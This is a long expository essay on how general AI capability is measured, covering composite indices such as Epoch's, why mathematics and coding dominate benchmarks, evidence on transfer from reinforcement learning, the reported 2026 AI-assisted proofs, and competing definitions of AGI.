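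The program estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, without filling in missing results. Suppose one model took only an old test, another took only a new one, and a third took both. The third model's scores show how much harder the new test is, so the program can compare the other two. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends carry little information. It also reports a range of plausible values for each model. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

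This way of handling missing scores works if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. If a company published only its model's best results and nobody else ran the remaining tests, the index would overrate that model. Coverage is also uneven because Epoch AI prioritizes the strongest models.

Epoch's benchmark weights come from the fitting process and are not set by hand. For a model with a capability near 145.4, an ARC-AGI score gives about seven times as much information as a WeirdML score if the two are equally noisy, because information grows with the square of the slope. A benchmark that ranks models differently from the rest will get a shallow slope or a large error term, and so will count for little. The single spatial test in a mostly verbal battery lost influence this way. A sound test of negotiation could have almost no influence because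 it measures something the other benchmarks don't.

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. Epoch's 2025 component analysis uses largely the same data, so it gives an idea of which domains they cover, although its weights are not the index's own. In that analysis, twelve benchmarks carried 80% of the weight in the first component. Three of them test mathematics, and five test programming if WeirdML and a test of designing objects through code are counted. These eight hold about 64% of the twelve benchmarks' combined weight. The others are science questions, trick questions, games and one mixed set.

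Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. The software and mathematics indices keep the difficulties and slopes from the main index but recalculate each model's capability using only one domain's benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. The separate indices help readers who care about one of the three fields, but Epoch could only build them for domains that already have several benchmarks.

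### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis calculates a composite score from tests that it runs itself with the same harness, which makes the scores easier to compare than results from many laboratories. Its staff choose the benchmarks and their weights, so the judgment about what matters is explicit. Epoch's weights instead depend on which benchmarks exist and how well their results agree.

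Zhu analysed 12 benchmarks from this leaderboard and calls four of them economic because they imitate paid work. One is GDPval, a set of tasks from many occupations. Another tests command-line work, and the other two test customer service conversations in which the model uses software tools. The remaining eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, retrieval from long texts and following instructions. If all 12 counted equally, the economic ones would have a third of the weight. This mixture has less pure mathematics and more office work than Epoch's, but nearly all of it still happens on a computer.

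Only 96 of the 421 configurations in Zhu's data had results on all 12 benchmarks, mostly because far fewer models had been run on the economic tests. When tests are expensive, even a company that runs its own has to leave some results missing.

### How two more domains can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models, A and B, have these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Exams | Negotiation | Physical tasks |
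|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 60 |

A leads B by 90 to 75 on the first three domains. When all five domains are weighted equally, A averages 68 and B averages 71. A leads overall only if negotiation and physical tasks together carry less than a third of the weight.

The rule for combining scores also matters. In an ordinary average, a gain in one domain offsets an equal loss in another, so A's index would stay the same if it lost ten points in physical tasks and gained ten in mathematics. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores together and takes the fifth root, penalizes uneven scores. It gives A about 61 and B about 71, so B's lead grows from 3 points to more than 9.

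Under the geometric mean, equal percentage changes in any domain's score have the same effect on the index. For model A, one extra point in physical tasks, where it scores 30, raises the index about as much as three extra points in mathematics, where it scores 90. A score of zero in any domain makes the whole index zero. This suits a job in which every part has to work, such as looking after an elderly person at home, but it would mislead a software company that needs a model only to write code. The geometric mean also requires a meaningful zero on each test, because adding ten points to both models' scores on one test can change their order, which cannot happen with an ordinary average.

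If one ability drove all five scores, A's lead in mathematics would carry over to negotiation, and only noise could cause the reversal. Strong correlations between existing benchmarks suggest that large reversals are uncommon, but those correlations come mainly from domains like the first three. An index whose weights are estimated from the scores would not necessarily solve the problem, because three benchmarks that agree can outweigh two that don't.

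### What successful prediction shows

The best argument for a single index is that it predicts scores on benchmarks not used to calculate it. Zhu tested this by hiding each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicting it from the other 11. The average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, while release timing and scale alone accounted for 46%. Using three factors instead of one average raised the 77% to 81%, so the scores contain some structure that a single average does not capture. The three factors had this advantage with linear methods, but the single average did better with methods based on decision trees.

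In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance. They could forecast how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside those benchmarks from the results of weaker ones. Kearns's structured model had a lower average error than their method when predicting hidden puzzle types, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the difference came from one of the 19 types.

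These are real achievements, particularly Zhu's, because serving a customer is not much like answering an exam question. A purchasing manager who knows a model's index can guess its score on a new office benchmark fairly well. The guess is less reliable for comparing models released in the same month, because part of the index's predictive power comes from differences between old and new models.

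The hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the visible ones, though. When Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three remained visible. Hiding all four would have been a harder test, but Zhu says the study did not run it. All 12 benchmarks also test the kind of work that companies currently train their models to do.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more benchmarks of the same kind may not show whether a model is generally capable. A model that answers many legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at questions that come with all the relevant text. Both descriptions fit its answers so far, but they lead to different predictions about a request that requires finding current law and comparing sources. Another thousand questions with the text supplied would not show which description is right. Similarly,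 a high index may reflect general capability or only skill at tasks that suit benchmarks, and results from another benchmark of the same kind will fit either explanation.

Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual correlate with the general component. This would be a much better test, but it is hard to do fairly. Outsiders do not know what a model saw in training, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known examples may make the models look more uneven than they are.

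### A scale without a natural unit

Even if one dimension were enough to rank models, it might not show how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the Epoch index with IQ. The zero and the size of a point are conventions on both scales, but this is not a problem. Celsius and Fahrenheit also have different zeros and degree sizes, and people can still say that one rise in temperature was twice as large as another.

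The formula determines which steps on the index count as equal. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit of capability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. With another common curve, the complementary log-log, which approaches 0% and 100% at different rates, the second step is only about 1.4 times as large as the first. Lewis argues that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, so the data cannot show which spacing is right.

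This has little effect on the ranking. Lewis finds that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain list of the models' ranks, so it is fairly reliable for saying that one model is ahead of another, at least for the tested domains. A claim that one new model was twice as big an advance as another relies on the curve, and Lewis objects that Epoch treats the scale as linear in capability without independent evidence.

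The choice of domains also affects spacing on the index. If most of the hardest benchmarks test coding, the upper part of the index measures coding more than the lower part does. A model especially good at coding will then rise above the earlier trend, even if its other abilities have improved no faster than before. Lewis suspects that this contributed to an acceleration in the index around the middle of 2024. Reasoning models appeared around then, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and the reasoning models may have been a larger advance. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need benchmarks with the same mixture of domains at every level of difficulty.

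## Why mathematics, code and exams became the standard tasks

Many of the benchmarks from around 2024 tested mathematics, coding or multi-step reasoning. Test designers had three reasons to favour such tasks: programs can mark the answers cheaply, questions with human scores already exist, and AI companies have their own uses for some of the skills.

Fast marking matters because researchers test models repeatedly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each model answer 90 problems from the AIME mathematics contest 32 times, for a total of 2,880 answers per model. A program can mark these almost instantly, but a person spending five minutes on each would need 240 hours. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) think mathematics became a popular stand-in for general reasoning because its problems are well defined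 and the answer is often a single number. For a similar reason, US Army psychologists in 1917 chose questions that a clerk could mark with a stencil.

Exams come with human results that a model's score can be compared with. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Examiners had already written the questions, and thousands of law graduates had provided the scores for comparison. But the comparison depends on who sat the exam. Eric Martínez argued in 2024 that the percentile came from February sittings, which attract many people who have failed before. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of July candidates overall and at about the 48th on the essays.

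AI companies also write a lot of software, so their own engineers can use a model that programs well, including to build the next model. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included some of the company's internal design and data-science tasks. Companies would have this reason to test programming even if marking were expensive. It does not explain the popularity of contest mathematics, since no company needs the answer to an AIME problem, but it may help explain why launch tables now have many rows for software and few for mathematics.

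### How the tests became training material

Companies now use automatic checks to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A task is verifiable if a program can check the answer easily and reliably, and the same program can then provide the reward.

Suppose a model attempts a contest problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. A grading program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A common method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text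 of the wrong ones less likely. Because the program does the grading, a company can repeat this for thousands of problems without paying anyone to read the answers or explain what was good about the correct ones.

The model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts get the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of this is *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸, or 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when it is 0.05. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), the reward for a programming task is therefore the share of hidden checks that the solution passes. A solution that passes 3 of 12 checks gets 0.25, and one that breaks a feature that worked before gets 0. Partial credit makes hard programming tasks more useful for training, but someone first has to divide success into parts that a program can check.

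Once researchers have a benchmark with an automatic check, they can easily produce training tasks of the same kind. Yin and colleagues trained models on problems from the MATH collection, then tested them partly on 500 other problems from it. Mehta and colleagues had experts write new programming tasks in the formats of two established benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. They observe that researchers usually show such training worked by reporting a higher score on a benchmark in the same format as the training data.

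Choosing what to measure therefore also means choosing what to teach models. Scores rise quickly in domains with automatic checks, partly because companies can train for them directly, and people then look to those domains for signs of progress. When designers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, companies produce training tasks to match. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, had reached version 4 by October 2026. The open model that Mehta and colleagues used scored 67.4% on version 2.1 and 1.4% on version 3, so version 3 again left plenty of room for scores to rise.

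A model might become better at comforting a bereaved customer, but without a test, nobody would see that improvement on a chart, and a company could not easily train for it. Mathematics and code, which do have tests, can therefore seem like the natural measures of AI progress even if nobody decided that they matter more than other work.

Companies can train on tasks that have no automatic check, but they need another way to score answers. For conversation, they often use a reward model, a second AI system trained on people's preferences to predict which answers they will like. Once the reward model exists, scoring answers takes little compute, but its predictions of human judgment can be wrong, a source of error that doesn't arise when comparing a numerical answer with the correct one.

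### The case that mathematics and code are special

These domains can be justified by more than convenience. A programming language can express any procedure that a computer can carry out, so a model that could write any program could automate a payroll, plan ambulance routes or control a factory. Mathematical proofs offer certainty because a sound proof checker can confirm a long argument without anyone having to trust its author, and it will reject a false proof however plausible it sounds.

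In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), this idea becomes a theorem. Chojecki treats an AI system as a source of text strings, each with some probability, and a task as a rule that gives each string a score between 0 and 1. Take any battery *B* with a finite number of tasks, and any margin of error ε, however small. The theorem states that there is another battery *B*′, scored only by combinations of mathematics and coding scorers, such that

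|*F*(*B*, *θ*) − *F*(*B*′, *θ*)| < ε

for every system *θ* in the chosen group, where *F* is the system's overall capability on a battery.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, a finite list of answers to each task must cover nearly everything any of the systems would produce, which is true if answers have a maximum length. Second, a small change in the scores must cause at most a proportionally small change in overall capability. An average satisfies this condition, but a pass mark does not, because a tiny change in score can turn a fail into a pass.

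These conditions are mild for most text benchmarks. The definition of a coding task is much more questionable. Chojecki's proof relies on tasks of the form "submit source code that exactly matches this string", which are scored by comparing two strings, without running a program. A suitably weighted sum of enough such comparisons can reproduce any finite table of scores.

Suppose the original task is to write a letter of condolence, and a panel of readers gives one letter 0.9 and another 0.3. The coding version gives 0.9 for matching the first letter exactly, 0.3 for matching the second, and so on for every letter a system is likely to write. It agrees with the panel only because it contains the panel's scores. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible letters would be far too many for any panel to read.

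The replacement battery keeps the original tasks and changes only how they are scored, so the system still has to write a letter of condolence. The theorem would therefore hold even if repairing software and writing letters were completely unrelated skills, and it gives no reason to think that a model good at the first will be good at the second. Chojecki suggests that compact coding datasets could eventually replace much of the varied material that companies use for training. That would require programming skill to carry over to other work, which the theorem does not cover.

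Much ordinary work also falls outside the theorem's definition of a task. A nurse's success depends on how the patient does, but two nurses could write identical notes about patients who fare very differently. A rule that scores only the text would give both nurses the same score.

Chojecki shows that mathematics alone is not universal even in this limited sense. A proof checker gives both condolence letters zero because neither is a proof. Any formula that combines the checker's scores must then give both letters the same value, *a*. If the panel gives one letter 0 and the other 1, *a* is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

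Chojecki argues for mathematics because checking a proof adds no noise. A proof checker always gives the same proof the same verdict, while two people may disagree about the quality of the same letter. This consistency is useful when a company needs millions of training rewards, and it is a better reason to single out formal mathematics than universality. It explains why mathematics is a good domain for training a model, but experiments are needed to show whether that training helps in other domains.

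### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

Transfer is improvement in one domain that results from training in another. *Math for AI* presents the hypothesis that models learn to reason more broadly by solving mathematical problems, as some neuroscience studies suggest people do. Huan and colleagues tested this on more than 20 open models that did well in mathematics, and found that for most of them the gains did not transfer to other domains.

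Those models differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematical problems in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct final answers. The table gives average scores, in percent.

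| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, health-care exams) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, false statements) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

In Huan and colleagues' experiments, imitation made the model much better at mathematics but less than half as good at ordinary language tasks, while reinforcement learning improved both. They report 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores they list average 51.0.

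Some of the apparent transfer may come from the model learning how to answer test questions. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain on other reasoning tasks came from a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The original model had little practice responding to requests, so it may have failed many of these questions because of how it presented its answers. The rise in programming, from 29.7% to 40.6%, is smaller but probably better evidence of transfer. The score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%.

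Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides a model's average relative gain in other domains by its gain in mathematics. This index can mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, so the scores themselves are a safer guide. A second fine-tuned model, which imitated shorter solutions, improved in mathematics by only a few points on average, yet its index for other reasoning was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for the model trained by reinforcement learning.

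Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choice and internal activity less than imitation did, which could help explain why the two methods differ. The finding is plausible because a model that learns from its own attempts is not trained to copy another model's style. But on non-reasoning tasks, their measure of internal change was almost the same for both methods (36.9 and 38.2) although the scores differed by 32 points, so that measure alone cannot explain the damage.

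*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined the same models in more detail, along with smaller ones. It tested five skills: calculating, listing all the possibilities, simulating a process, retrieving facts and spotting errors. A physics problem about a block on a spring, for example, requires recalling conservation of energy, following the block's motion, calculating its speed and checking the units. A single mark for the final answer would not show which step went wrong.

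Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly balanced, while imitation often improved one skill and weakened others. In a model with 4 billion parameters, imitation roughly tripled the score for spotting errors in mathematics but lowered simulation and listing below their original levels. Both methods changed about 98% of the parameters by similar amounts, so the size of the update does not explain the difference. Bai and colleagues also found that both methods transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks. Their study partly reused the models from Huan and colleagues, so it adds more detail than independent confirmation.

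*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026) provides independent evidence for the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. Its models learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and were then tested on school arithmetic problems, which were not in the training data. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these problems from 83% to 88%, while imitation alone left it at 82%.

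### Training on conversation works almost as well

Yin and colleagues also trained models on conversation. They used the same method to train copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on contest mathematics, with rewards from an automatic check. Another was trained on open-ended chat, with rewards from a reward model that was never given a correct answer.

| Training | Contest mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
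|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with an automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics greatly improved programming, although the training set contained almost no programming problems. It also improved conversation, so the people who expected mathematics to have wider benefits were partly right. But training on chat improved mathematics and programming nearly as much, and conversation considerably more. If a domain is central because training on it improves other domains, conversation was at least as central as mathematics in this experiment.

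Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap in conversation. A model from an earlier project, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 65.0 on the same conversation test. An automatic check rewards a correct final answer, and a model trained this way apparently learns little about the other qualities people want in a reply.

The conversation scores should be treated with some caution because another language model judged the replies, and it may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The chat-trained model still led when the scoring discounted length and formatting, so longer answers alone don't explain its lead. The math-trained model did slightly better on the hardest contest problems, scoring 14.3% on AIME compared with 11.7%. The main results come from a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

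Training in one domain can also fail to improve results in another, even when answers in both can be checked automatically. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), models trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. On a puzzle test, only training on puzzles made much difference. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that the benefit to other domains varied sharply with the training domain.

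*When Domains Interact* hypothesizes that models had seen little logic and puzzle material in their initial training on text. Reinforcement learning on mathematics might then mainly help a model use knowledge it already has. If so, it should transfer well to programming, which is plentiful online, and poorly to work that people seldom write down. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested teaching, negotiation or care, so their results do not show how far transfer extends to such work.

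### Gains that stay within one coding benchmark

Even within programming, a model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming a better programmer. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) examines seven models that other researchers had trained for the software repairs in SWE-bench. The training had raised their SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points.

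Shibaev and colleagues then gave the models three other kinds of task from Django, a web-development project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models had to write a missing piece of code, complete a half-written one or repair a broken one. A fourth test used self-contained programming puzzles. Across all four tests, the models scored lower than the original models in 18 of 28 comparisons. Skywork-SWE, which had gained 31 points on SWE-bench, fell from 47.4% to 41.8% on repairs, even though the broken code came from Django.

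Many of the differences were small, and each model had only one attempt at each task, so the results are better evidence that the gains did not transfer than that the training did widespread harm. The models had also trained to work in many steps with software tools, whereas Shibaev and colleagues asked for a single answer without tools. Two of the models sometimes failed to follow the instructions for the new tasks. A company that uses such a model only to fix reported faults might not mind these limits, but it should not expect a better programming assistant in general.

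Mehta and colleagues got a much better result two months later. They trained a large open model by reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks, and its scores rose by between 4.7 and 20.0 points on all six of the outside benchmarks they tried. The largest rise was on a set of 20 projects that can each take many hours, where the model completed five, up from one before training. The original model had often come close. On one benchmark, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Mehta and colleagues think the model mainly learned to finish its work, by keeping track of every requirement and testing the result properly.

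The training method may explain much of the contrast. In Shibaev and colleagues' comparison, only DeepSWE-Preview improved more often than it declined, and Mehta and colleagues report that it was trained by reinforcement learning alone. One model is weak evidence, but it fits the results from mathematics. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which produced the training tasks, so they had an interest in showing that the tasks were useful.

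All six benchmarks still test work at a computer that a program can check. But finishing a job carefully is useful in almost any occupation, and the same group reports earlier evidence that such habits can transfer between domains. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3% after training on office tasks that included no software engineering. People who rely on coding benchmarks usually assume that the benefit goes the other way, from programming to office work.

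### The mathematical results of 2026

During 2026, AI systems went from solving contest problems to settling famous open questions. De Toffoli and Duede describe the sequence in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. In October, it released hundreds more results. According to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, there were 377, most of them from a single prompt.

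On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the same day.

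The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and several separate proof checkers accepted every step.

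These results show that AI systems can do more than answer exam questions with known answers. Claude could not have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none was known. Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude over months of work on the proof, so it shows what an expert and a model can do together. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

A proof checker can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but experts still had to check that the statement in Mathlib expresses the Riemann hypothesis. They could do this because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis means. There is no comparable statement of what makes a lesson well taught or a negotiation fair, so even a very able model has no agreed target to search for.

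Explaining the proof to human readers, another task in the same project, had no automatic check. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes* as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is not a clean comparison between checked and unchecked work, because the proof may be so complicated that anyone would struggle to explain it. But it is consistent with Yin and colleagues' finding that training with automatic checks does less for the quality of open-ended writing.

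Terence Tao, another mathematician McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to focus less on generating proofs and more on explaining and organising them. If they follow that advice, theorem-proving scores will reflect a smaller part of their work, even as the scores rise. De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof has to give people understanding. Their objection concerns what mathematicians should value, not whether the theorem is true.

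In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Models have nevertheless had trouble with tasks that people find easy, such as reading analogue clocks, so success in mathematics doesn't mean that AI can do everything people find easier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. The results in mathematics and programming support this fairly well. They also give companies a reason to write automatic checks for other work, as Surge AI's experts did for 700 of their tasks. To do this for teaching, a company would first have to decide what a pupil should be able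 to do after a good lesson, then wait to find out whether the pupil could do it.

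## What "general" means and which tasks each meaning requires

Whether an AI system must be able to teach to count as general depends on what "general" means. Some researchers require the full range of human mental abilities. Others require the ability to do most paid work, or to learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently. Still others think that no finite set of tasks can justify the word. Each view requires different evidence, so the same system could count as general on one view but not another.

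### The full range of human abilities

People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so one approach is to list their mental abilities and require a machine to have them all. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory provides such a list. Raymond Cattell separated fluid reasoning, which people use on new problems, from accumulated knowledge, and John Horn added other broad abilities such as visual processing and memory. Horn rejected a general factor, but Carroll's 1993 survey found one above a similar set of broad abilities. Kevin McGrew later merged the two models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises his version as having more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad ones in the middle and general intelligence at the top. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

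In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, turned the theory into a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. They argue for using psychologists' tests because a system can do well on a complex benchmark by using its strengths to cover its weaknesses, while simpler tests can isolate a missing ability, such as remembering yesterday's grocery list. They divide general intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

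| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
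| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

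Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, though two graders may disagree. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, because the standard is an educated adult, not a mathematician. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not raise a model's total. The score can't track progress at the frontier of mathematics, but this fits the definition, since more skill in one domain does not make a system broader.

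### How much the weights matter

Equal weighting still reflects the designer's choices, because an area counts for more when it is divided into more abilities. McGrew's version has one broad ability for long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, so it counts for 20 of the 100 points. They accept that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend reporting the ten scores as well as the total, because a system that scored 90 but could not store memories would be badly impaired.

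Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the domains do not matter equally. A system that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, while a slow one can still learn and reason. He suggests weighting each ability mainly by how strongly it is related to the general factor in people, and partly by whether other abilities depend on it.

The list also omits six of McGrew's 16 abilities: specialised knowledge, smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, physical coordination and speed of movement. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. This is a reasonable aim, but they include hearing a rhythm, which also needs a sensor.

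The next table shows the two models' totals, recalculated from their domain scores under different choices. The last row adds the five bodily abilities and gives both models zero for them, since neither has a body.

| Domains and weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, equal weights | 27.0 | 57.0 |
| Memory storage and retrieval combined into one domain | 27.8 | 61.1 |
| Working memory and speed removed | 27.5 | 62.5 |
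| Reynolds's suggested weights | 29.8 | 63.9 |
| Five bodily abilities added, equal weights | 18.0 | 38.0 |

Reynolds wanted to stop systems without lasting memory from scoring so well, but his weights raise GPT-5's total. He lowers the weight for storage from 10% to 7%. His separate proposal, to teach a system something and test it again after a delay, addresses the problem more directly.

None of the three reweightings changes GPT-5's total by more than seven points, which is far below the 30-point gap between the two models. Adding the bodily abilities lowers its total by 19 points. In this case, which domains are included matters more than how they are weighted.

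### Whether the human list fits machines

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory groups abilities by how scores correlate among people, and machines' scores may not group the same way. Ilić and Gignac's data on 591 models did not fit those groupings. In his later paper, Reynolds points out that the theory can still help organise a test battery's content so that it doesn't consist entirely of one familiar kind of task. Treating each score as a measure of a distinct capacity inside the machine requires separate evidence, and so does using the scores to predict anything.

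Speed shows why. A person's reaction time partly reflects how their mind works, but Jo and Wilson (2026) note in *Position* that an AI system's delay often depends on its hardware, the network and how the server groups requests. A company could therefore gain points for speed by buying faster chips. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also consider processing speed and working memory uninformative about AI. Those two domains make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

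The score for memory depends on what the evaluator allows. Many systems keep earlier conversations in their prompt or look them up in a database, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a workaround that hides a missing ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists memory conditions among the choices that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition leaves to the evaluator. The right rule depends on whether the evaluator is studying the mind or predicting what the system will get done. A psychologist would not let someone use a diary in a memory test, but an employer who wants people to turn up to meetings would be happy for them to use one.

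Even equal scores do not show that a machine works like a person. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments, which its developers proposed as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. On a standard decision task, other language models given only information about the task's structure matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Predicting people's choices is therefore weak evidence that a model thinks as they do. This matters for generality because a person who does well on one memory test will usually do well on others, but a machine that passes the test in a different way may not.

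Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's suggestion that researchers treat AI as an "alien intelligence". She would adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, because nobody assumes their minds are organised like an educated adult's.

### Profiles instead of totals

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also compares AI systems with people but does not combine the results into a total score. It lists ten faculties, including several that Hendrycks and colleagues do not treat as separate domains: attention, learning, social cognition, and metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking). A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI systems under the same conditions, including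 the same access to tools. Each system would get a percentile for each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system above the human median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. Few people would meet this standard. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, one adult in 11 would be above the median in all ten. With no correlation, it would be one in 1,024. Societies manage because people with different strengths divide the work, but this standard requires one system to be above the median in every faculty.

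Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for this framework's problem solving, perception and knowledge categories, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public DeepMind competition to create the missing tests.

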